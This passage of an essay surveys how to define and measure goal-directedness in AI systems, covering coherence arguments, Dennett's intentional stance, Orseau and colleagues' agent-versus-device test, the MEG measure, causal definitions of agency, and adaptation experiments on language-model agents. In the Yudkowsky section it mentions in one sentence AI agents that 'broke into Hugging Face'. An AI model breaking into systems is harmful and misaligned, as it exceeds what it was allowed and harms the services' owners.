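One could still describe the language-model agent as maximising a utility function by counting its memory as part of the state. The same approach works for the task with the two rooms, because if the state records which button the system pressed last, the reward can be higher for pressing the other one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the difference in terms of the axioms. Suppose someone's preferences over histories satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If rewards can depend on the whole history, one can always reproduce these preferences by setting the reward for each step to the change in utility it brings:

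r = u(history including this step) − u(history before it).

Markov rewards require a fifth axiom. Roughly, an earlier step may weaken a preference between two possible futures but may not reverse it. The two-room task violates this axiom because whichever direction is pressed in the first room, pressing the opposite direction is preferable in the second. Bowling and colleagues treat the fifth axiom as a condition that only some goals meet. A system can satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and still violate the fifth.

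### Whether training supplies the restriction

In 2026 Yudkowsky argued that Shah's objection misses how the original argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning usually grades a system by later outcomes. A system that runs in circles gets poor grades, even if some strange preference over histories would justify its behaviour, so training would eliminate such preferences. Natural selection has done much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked their options. Yudkowsky adds that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have done so if they had made arbitrary, inconsistent decisions at every step.

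The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this argument contains two claims. The first is that the system cares about outcomes, and the second is that a capable system which cares about outcomes will behave like a utility maximiser. Coherence arguments support only the second. Byrnes thinks the first is likely to be true of future AI systems, partly because developers already train them on tasks whose results a program can check. But the first claim is about how people build AI systems, and it needs separate evidence.

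Byrnes gives the example of a school class that trades pretend shares. If the pupils care only about moving prices to numbers they find funny, they will pass up easy profits. Another participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving more consistent traders to dominate the market. This reply works because a market gives influence to whoever makes money, but it doesn't show that the pupils were failing by their own standards.

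Byrnes is right that caring about outcomes is an added premise, and Shah doesn't deny that it may be true. Shah also expects people to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to deriving this from the theorems. Yudkowsky's premise is quite plausible for a chess network trained only on wins, draws and losses, but even then, as Levine warns, a trained system may not pursue what its training rewarded. An observer who relies on the premise must also know how the system was trained, whereas the original test required knowing only its choices. Grace's argument that incoherent systems face pressure to change is also about how systems develop.

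### Limiting utility to simple functions

Shah's utility function for a complicated policy is also complicated, because it has to specify the right action after every history. If a system can make any of ten observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible sequences of observations after 100 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a system that looks up an unrelated action for each one. One of Shah's readers, who co-wrote the earlier paper with the similar construction, argued on these grounds that real AI systems must be far from arbitrary.

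Shah accepts that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the system, and simple functions seem more likely to describe recognisable goals.

But a limit on complexity doesn't exclude simple systems. The random robot's utility function needs only the rule that every twitch scores 1, and the rock's is about as short as a utility function can be. The rock's function is no shorter than a plain description of what the rock does, whereas "win the game" is much shorter than a list of the chess network's moves in every position, so attributing a goal to the network may save an observer a great deal of work.

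## Agency as the predictive value of ascribing a goal

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) had already based an account of belief and desire on this kind of saving. It describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, an opponent traces the flow of energy through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopelessly laborious. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as designed and works through its program step by step. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the machine as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out what such a player would do. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so anyone who wanted to beat one had to use the intentional stance.

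*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the procedure. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, the observer can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain. In chess, the method usually reduces a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen, though it rarely singles out one.

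Dennett claims that any system this strategy predicts reliably in many different situations really does have beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett considers an objection very close to Shah's. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, so if behaving this way is enough to have beliefs, everything has them. Dennett replies that this interpretation gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

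Shah's utility function has the same defect, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the policy does. We might therefore repair the coherence proposal by asking whether ascribing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical description does, rather than whether some utility function fits that behaviour.

Whether one prediction is better than another may depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict human behaviour from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that people are agents only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

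Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something real. Suppose a woman says on the phone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and would find the human's success almost magical. The car would probably have arrived even if many of those details had been different, and physics alone doesn't reveal that pattern. Dennett concludes that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. In 1971 he had put more weight on the observer, calling something an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

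According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone can think of that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, with a few errors, stating that rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows until the rule saves nothing. "It wants to win" could be a rule of this kind for a chess network, with its blunders as the exceptions.

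A short description does not have to mention a goal. Newton's laws, for example, describe the path of a falling stone concisely without ascribing a goal to it. A test based on short descriptions must therefore compare descriptions that ascribe goals with descriptions that don't, and define precisely what counts as each. Levine finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but thinks "goal" and "belief" still need precise definitions.

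### Fernandez's reply to Shah

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, applies this idea to Shah's twitching robot. Fernandez accepts that the robot perfectly maximises some utility function and that this doesn't make it goal-directed. It would be goal-directed if modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser were the best way to predict it.

One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could do so by modeling the whole world, working out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picking the one that scores highest on Shah's utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing more. Ascribing a goal is more useful for a chess program, at least to a human opponent, who can predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by running its code by hand.

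Fernandez distinguishes two possible meanings of "best". It could refer to the time and effort a prediction takes, which depends on the observer's abilities and needs, or to the length of the shortest program that predicts the system, which depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. That amount matters little for a system with complicated behaviour, but it could decide the result for a thermostat, where both descriptions fit in a sentence.

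Shah thought this account of goal-directedness was compatible with the original objection, and had suggested something similar earlier, but denied that it could be used to argue that AI is dangerous. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptop is trying to do something, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. One reply was that the definition should also cover mice, which are agents but not dangerous. On this view, danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes.

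Another reader thought the definition might not save any work. To find out whether the maximiser model predicts an AI system well, someone has to work out what the system would do and compare that with the model's predictions. Anyone who can do that could check directly whether the system would deceive people.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. Given a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step, the paper compares how well the outputs are explained by treating the system as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes.

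Neither explanation is a single hypothesis. The device explanation is a mixture of many possible devices, each with a weight that says how plausible it was beforehand. The probability that this mixture gives to a series of outputs is

M_d = Σ w(d) × P(outputs given inputs and d), summed over the devices d.

The agent explanation is a mixture of goals, each of which has its own weight and predicts the outputs of something that pursues it:

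M_g = Σ w(u) × P(outputs given inputs and pursuit of u), summed over the utility functions u.

Orseau and colleagues give the two explanations a prior probability of one half each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent given outputs) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The test used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. That gives 6 × 4 = 24 possible contexts, and more than 10^14 ways of assigning one move to each.

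Devices can also behave randomly, with some probability of making each of the four moves in each context. Every possible set of probabilities counts as equally plausible at the start. So if the triangle has been in a context N times and made a certain move n of those times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4) the next time. If the triangle always turns left at walls, the mixture gives that move a probability of 1/4 the first time, then 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

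The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues calculate the best moves from every position. The agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and every value of ε from 0 to 1 counts as equally plausible beforehand. If there is only one best move at each position, a path of T moves, of which K are best, has the probability

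P = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, K) × (1/3)^(T−K),

where C(T, K) is the number of ways of choosing K moves from T. For example, ten moves that are all best for reaching the red balloon have a probability of 1/11 under that goal. A triangle that moved at random would make those ten moves less than once in a million tries.

In one run, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities with the sign reversed, so a lower number means a better prediction. The device mixture gets 18.16 and the agent mixture gets 11.31. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

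e^(−11.31) / (e^(−18.16) + e^(−11.31)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6.85)) ≈ 0.999.

The other runs gave these results:

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | More probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
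| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The triangle that runs in circles counts as a device, with odds of more than 200 million to one. The triangle that follows walls also counts as a device, even though an onlooker might say that it wants to avoid them, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path very well and none of the four goals does. The triangle that takes a roundabout route still counts as an agent, because the agent mixture allows for mistakes and no simple set of reactions would get it to the balloon.

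The triangle that switches goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues also assume for this run that an agent's goal may change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If goals must stay the same, the agent mixture scores 92.14, far worse than the device mixture's 64.49. An observer could therefore classify the triangle as an agent or a device from the same path, depending on whether the observer allows for goal changes.

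The device explanation has a probability of 0.92 for the random triangle, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. Giving each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two explanations, so the better one gets the larger share even when both predict badly.

### Stones, thermostats and AlphaGo

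Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. They classify one of these, a falling stone, as a device. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and it is easier to use Newton's laws from the start.

The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Dennett also treats it as a minimal case, but gives another reason. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to temperature in particular. As we gave it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, it could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and Dennett thinks it would make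 more sense to say that it had beliefs about heat.

The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, can choose a move directly from the position, without searching through possible continuations. Orseau and colleagues argue that the network strongly invites the intentional stance even though it only reacts to its input. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. The same argument applies to the chess network. On this account, a fixed rule from positions to moves can be an agent, whether or not the network contains anything that looks like a goal.

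This verdict is more intuitive than calculated. Applying the formula from the grid would require knowing the best moves in every position, which nobody can compute for Go. An observer would have to use another model of good play, such as a stronger program, and the network's score would depend on how closely its style matched that program's.

The result also depends on how the observer weights descriptions. Orseau and colleagues consider using every possible computer program as a device, with a weight of 2^(−length), so that short programs count for more. But one of these programs takes a goal and works out how to pursue it. An observer can turn any agent into a device by combining that program with a description of the agent's goal, so the agent explanation can never score better by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to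 run. The agent explanation may then score better for every system, because its planning time isn't penalised. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty for goals that take a long time to describe.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two classes. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

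Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before choosing a direction. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. We want to know how well the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts this behaviour.

Suppose getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that a goal-directed mouse always succeeds, so they consider every level of expected utility that a mouse could reach, from −1 to 1. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that makes the mouse's choices as random as possible while still reaching that level. This policy gives the prediction that assumes the least beyond the goal and the level of success.

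For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse could get the same expected utility by always finding cheese on the right and finding cheese on the left with probability 0.6, but the goal doesn't explain why it would do better on the right. The highest-entropy policy with an expected utility of 0.6 treats both sides alike and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

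The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ (log q(action given situation) − log(1/n)) ].

Here q ranges over the highest-entropy policies for U, the sum is over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E is the average when the system follows π. The formula measures how much better the best q predicts the system than random guessing does.

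For this mouse, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, while random guessing scores ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that goes either way at random scores 0.

Rescaling the utilities, moving their zero point or multiplying them by −1 doesn't change the score. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of −0.6, and the highest-entropy policy with that expected utility predicts its behaviour just as well, so it also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistently avoiding cheese is no more of an accident than consistently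 finding it. Someone who disagrees can make the score negative for every policy that does worse than random.

The score is zero whenever the system cannot affect what the utility function depends on. It is also zero if the system has only one possible action, since that action can be predicted perfectly without ascribing a goal. So a rock scores zero, even if it blocks a pipe. But this holds only if the observer treats the rock as having no other possible actions. If we pretend that it could have moved, staying put gets the maximum score for a utility function that values its present position.

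The thermostat does much better under MEG than under the other method. Heating a cold room and not heating a warm one is like always going to the cheese, so a reliable thermostat gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room comfortable. But MEG compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing, not with a simple mechanical rule that might predict the thermostat equally well. A high score therefore doesn't by itself satisfy the repair based on Dennett's lectern example.

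### Leaving out the system's own actions

Shah's construction would make MEG useless if utility could depend on anything. Any policy that always takes a definite action would get the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and by leaving out the system's actions.

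A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0.69 if utility can depend on the direction, because it perfectly maximises the utility of going right. It scores 0 if utility can depend only on whether it gets the cheese. It gets the cheese half of the time, so assuming that it wants the cheese, or wants to avoid it, predicts its movements no better than chance.

When the observer doesn't know which goal to ascribe to the system, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, just three functions need to be considered: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that treats the two alike.

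MacDermott and colleagues warn that calculating a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. The text is the model's action, so with a rich enough class of utility functions, any model that always gives the same output for the same input would get the maximum score. For a language-model agent, we would have to measure goal-directedness with respect to something its text brings about, such as which flights it books.

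The variables also need to include the user's instructions. Suppose a travel assistant books a flight to whichever city the user names. The assistant may seem not to care where people go if utility can depend only on the destination, but it is clearly trying to match the destination to the request if utility can depend on both.

### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square above where its move would have taken it. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10, and every other square −1.

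One experiment measured MEG for a policy that aims for the goal but acts at random for a proportion ε of the time. MEG was calculated for the environment's own reward and for the highest-scoring utility function that a small neural network could find. With ε = 0.1, the scores were 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the function the network found. With ε = 0.9, both were below 0.1.

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four:

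| Length of goal | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the environment's reward is much lower when the goal is longer, because more policies then do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. The other score stays high because an optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks as if the policy is aiming only for those squares, which are harder to reach by accident.

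The function that best predicts a system's behavior may not show what its goal is. The policy was optimal for a reward that valued all four squares, but the function that predicted it best valued only some of them. When the goal was a single square, the function that the network found scored 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the environment's own reward. The search can stop before it reaches the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the best score.

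The two experiments also suggest that the score depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the observer expects. The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, but a policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. A likely reason is that MEG's highest-entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a policy that sometimes acts at random is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' model make mistakes at the same rate everywhere, so that model would have suited this policy better.

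### Comparing a policy with random ones

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses a similar measure, a ratio that compares how likely a policy is to result from pursuing a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to be picked at random. Nobody can list all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

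They trained classifiers on 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which reward-pursuing policies did less often. But in environments with less structure, the optimal policies for different reward functions were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so they were hard to distinguish from random ones.

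Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one or ten. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could tell these groups apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence about how a model was trained, but it would be evidence about the model's goals only if training on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, which the experiment did not test.

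### Choosing the candidate goals

The triangle in the grid was tested against only four possible goals. If it had been heading for an empty corner, none of them might have predicted its path well, and it could have counted as a device. MEG has the same weakness, because a system that strongly pursues a goal nobody thought to measure can get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence of its absence.

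Orseau and colleagues' method penalises adding goals, because the goals share the prior probability. Suppose we went from four balloons to four million equally weighted goals, and none of the new ones fitted the straight path to the magenta balloon. The agent mixture's score would rise by ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, from 11.31 to about 25.1. That is above the device mixture's score of 18.16, so the method would now classify the triangle as a device, though a longer path could make it an agent again. MEG has no such penalty, because it uses the best function in the class however many others there are. Enlarging the class can raise the MEG score but never lower it, so the observer has to keep the class small enough for a high score to be meaningful.

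A good score for one goal also doesn't show that the system has that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this kind of measure shows that behaviour comes close to maximising some function, not that the function is the agent's own. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. A system working towards something next week will therefore also appear to be working towards whatever has to happen tomorrow to bring it about, and the scores may not show which of the two it ultimately wants.

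Finally, both methods require knowledge of how the world responds to actions. Orseau and colleagues can judge a single path, but only because they know the whole grid and can calculate the best route to each balloon. To calculate MEG, researchers must be able to run other policies in the system's environment, so a record of what the system did is not enough. The MEG score also applies only to the situations the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the world and get very different scores.

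These requirements are easy to meet in a small grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions needed to identify a system's goal from behavioural experiments. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the system must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. For example, observers of an agent that books flights cannot fully model the websites and payment systems it acts on, or rerun them with a thousand other policies.

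## Agency as adaptation to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues object to Orseau and colleagues' method because a goal can predict everything a system does without being the reason the system does it. Their example is the rock that blocks a pipe perfectly, but only by accident. They also object that some behaviour is too simple to compress. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, one bit records the choice, and no goal can describe it more briefly.

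Orseau and colleagues could answer that "it stays where it is" predicts the rock as well as any goal does. A harder case for them would be a table of chess moves that someone filled in at random and that, by extraordinary luck, contained excellent moves. "It wants to win" would be by far the shortest description of the table, but nothing chose those moves because they win.

Kenton and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition requires that the system's rule for acting would change, so reacting to events is not enough. A thermostat reacts whenever the temperature changes, but it follows the same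 rule throughout.

### Changes a system can learn about

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the end squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose.

The model has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on the others. These mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the chance that it slips, and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

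An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. If she picks the mouse up and puts it in the left square on one occasion, she changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't take this into account when it chooses. If she puts sand on the ice before a long run of trials, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn that it slips less and adjust its rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls the first kind of intervention post-policy and the second pre-policy. Only pre-policy interventions can test for agency, because even a clever mouse can't adapt to a change it has no way of knowing about.

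One reader of Kenton and colleagues' paper objected that physical systems don't divide neatly into ordinary variables and mechanisms. A co-author replied that the division comes from repetition. Suppose a gambler plays a set of slot machines repeatedly. The first payout depends on the machines' odds, and the gambler's second choice depends on the first payout. If we leave the first round out of the model, the odds are linked directly to the gambler's way of choosing.

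This works best for slow learners. Roman Leventov, another reader, pointed out that people can change a policy after a single event. A language-model agent might read one error message and avoid that tool for the rest of the session. To apply the definition to such systems, an experimenter has to establish what the system could have learned, rather than assume that a one-off change is too brief to matter.

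### The mouse on the ice

Suppose the mouse slips with probability 0.25, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and getting the cheese has utility 1. If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese by staying on course when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so it should choose right. Changing the two mechanisms gives these results:

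| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row, the mouse should set off to the left because it will probably slip to the right. Some changes don't change the best choice. If the chance of slipping rises only to 0.4, setting off to the right still succeeds 58% of the time, so a mouse that keeps doing so hasn't failed the test.

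A mouse that wants the cheese therefore responds to changes in both mechanisms. To find out which outcome the mouse values as an end in itself, the experimenter cuts the links between the variables. Suppose the mouse now gets the cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese affects no other variable in this model, so the experimenter has no further link to cut and identifies getting the cheese as the utility.

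Another test identifies the decision by making the mouse end up in a random square whichever way it sets off. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is, so its earlier response depended on its choice having consequences. The smell of cheese on the right would also change if the cheese were usually on the left, but it isn't a decision, because it would change whether or not the smell affected anything.

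Kenton and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. The first changes one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, records which variables respond, and repeats the experiment with the links cut. The second uses the results to label decisions and utilities and to group them into agents. They prove that the algorithms recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

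- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always picks between them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions respond to changed consequences in the way described above.
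- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

These conditions are demanding. The first fails when a robot assistant shares its user's utility, and the algorithms then count the two as a single agent. Under weaker conditions, the second algorithm still finds every decision but may also label other things as decisions. The experimenter must have included an outcome that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and must be able to change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter included.

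### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

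They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. If the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a network with fixed weights would still play moves that lead towards checkmating its opponent. Retraining it under the new rules would produce a different policy. So the training process is an agent, but the trained network generally is not.

This contradicts Orseau and colleagues, who thought there was a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network. Their description is more useful in an ordinary game, because an opponent who assumes the network isn't trying to win will probably lose. Kenton and colleagues' verdict is more useful for predicting what the network would do if the conditions for winning changed.

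Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and would find it strange to call a system together with its history an agent. Another problem is that almost anything made for a purpose passes the test once we include its history. A doorstop passes, and so does a rock that a plumber chose to block the pipe, since the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Passing the test in this way shows that there was an agent somewhere in the object's past, but doesn't make the object itself an agent.

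One author accepted a similar distinction in the discussion. If humans had evolved under different conditions, they would have different spinal reflexes, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Humans can also adapt without evolving again, and the author suggested calling systems that can do this "proper agents". In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the difference as one of timescale. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations.

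### A language model with fixed weights

A language model may get a different verdict from the chess network. Its weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its response also depends on its context, the text it has received so far. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' and require a system to adapt in a way that maintains or improves its performance. They exclude the thermostat but credit language models with "contextual" adaptation, which changes behaviour without changing the weights.

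Whether this counts as changing a policy depends on what we include in a situation. If a situation includes everything the model has read, the model has one fixed policy from histories to actions. But the gambler at the slot machines may also follow a fixed rule for learning from payouts, and if a fixed rule ruled out adaptation, the gambler wouldn't be an agent either. A better test is whether what the system has learned about the consequences of its actions changes how it acts later. A language-model agent can pass this test, but the thermostat can't, because it never registers whether the heater warms the room.

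A drawback of this test is that very simple programs can pass it. A program that keeps using a tool until it fails and then switches to another adapts to changed consequences, so it counts as an agent in a minimal sense. Anyone who wants to exclude such programs has to add a requirement about how widely or how well a system adapts.

In experiments, language models differ greatly in how well they adapt when the consequences of their actions change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave four language-model agents three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at any given time. The working group changed without warning while the tool descriptions stayed the same, so an agent could discover the change only from the results of its calls. When the new working group was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed the task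 on 87% of turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 39%.

GPT-5.5 did this mostly by trying several groups on the same turn, and only about a quarter of its calls went to the group that worked. An agent that tries everything will succeed whichever tools work, so it has little need to adapt. GPT-5.5 could therefore have succeeded without adapting, so its failure to settle on the right group isn't evidence that it has no goal.

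Ye then instructed the agents to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for using only the working group after each change rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but the scores of the other two models barely changed. The same model can therefore adapt well or badly depending on its instructions, so we should test the model together with its instructions, memory and tools.

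*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found weaker adaptation in Centaur, a model meant to simulate participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. On average, Centaur moved only slightly away from the option that had become worse, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

### Experiments that could settle the case

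Researchers who study animal learning have long needed to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its causal link to its consequences and the value of those consequences. The mouse on the ice meets both conditions, because the ice affects where its choice leads and the location of the cheese affects what each square is worth.

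*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the two standard experiments. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts getting the food whether or not it presses. A goal-directed animal presses less. In the other, an animal learns two actions that yield two different foods. The experimenter then lets it eat one of the foods until it is full. A goal-directed animal should now prefer the action that yields the other food.

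Something like the lever experiment is possible with language models. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

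*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies this idea to GPT-4. A user reports a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when the user says that an ambulance is already coming, then it intended to get the user to call one.

However, the model may only be repeating what people say in each of these situations. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) raises this problem for studies that ascribe human psychiatric states to language models. In one study, GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read traumatic stories and fell after it read relaxation texts. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers how a person would respond to the texts, and the models predicted both changes. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish an anxiety-like state from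 the model continuing familiar text.

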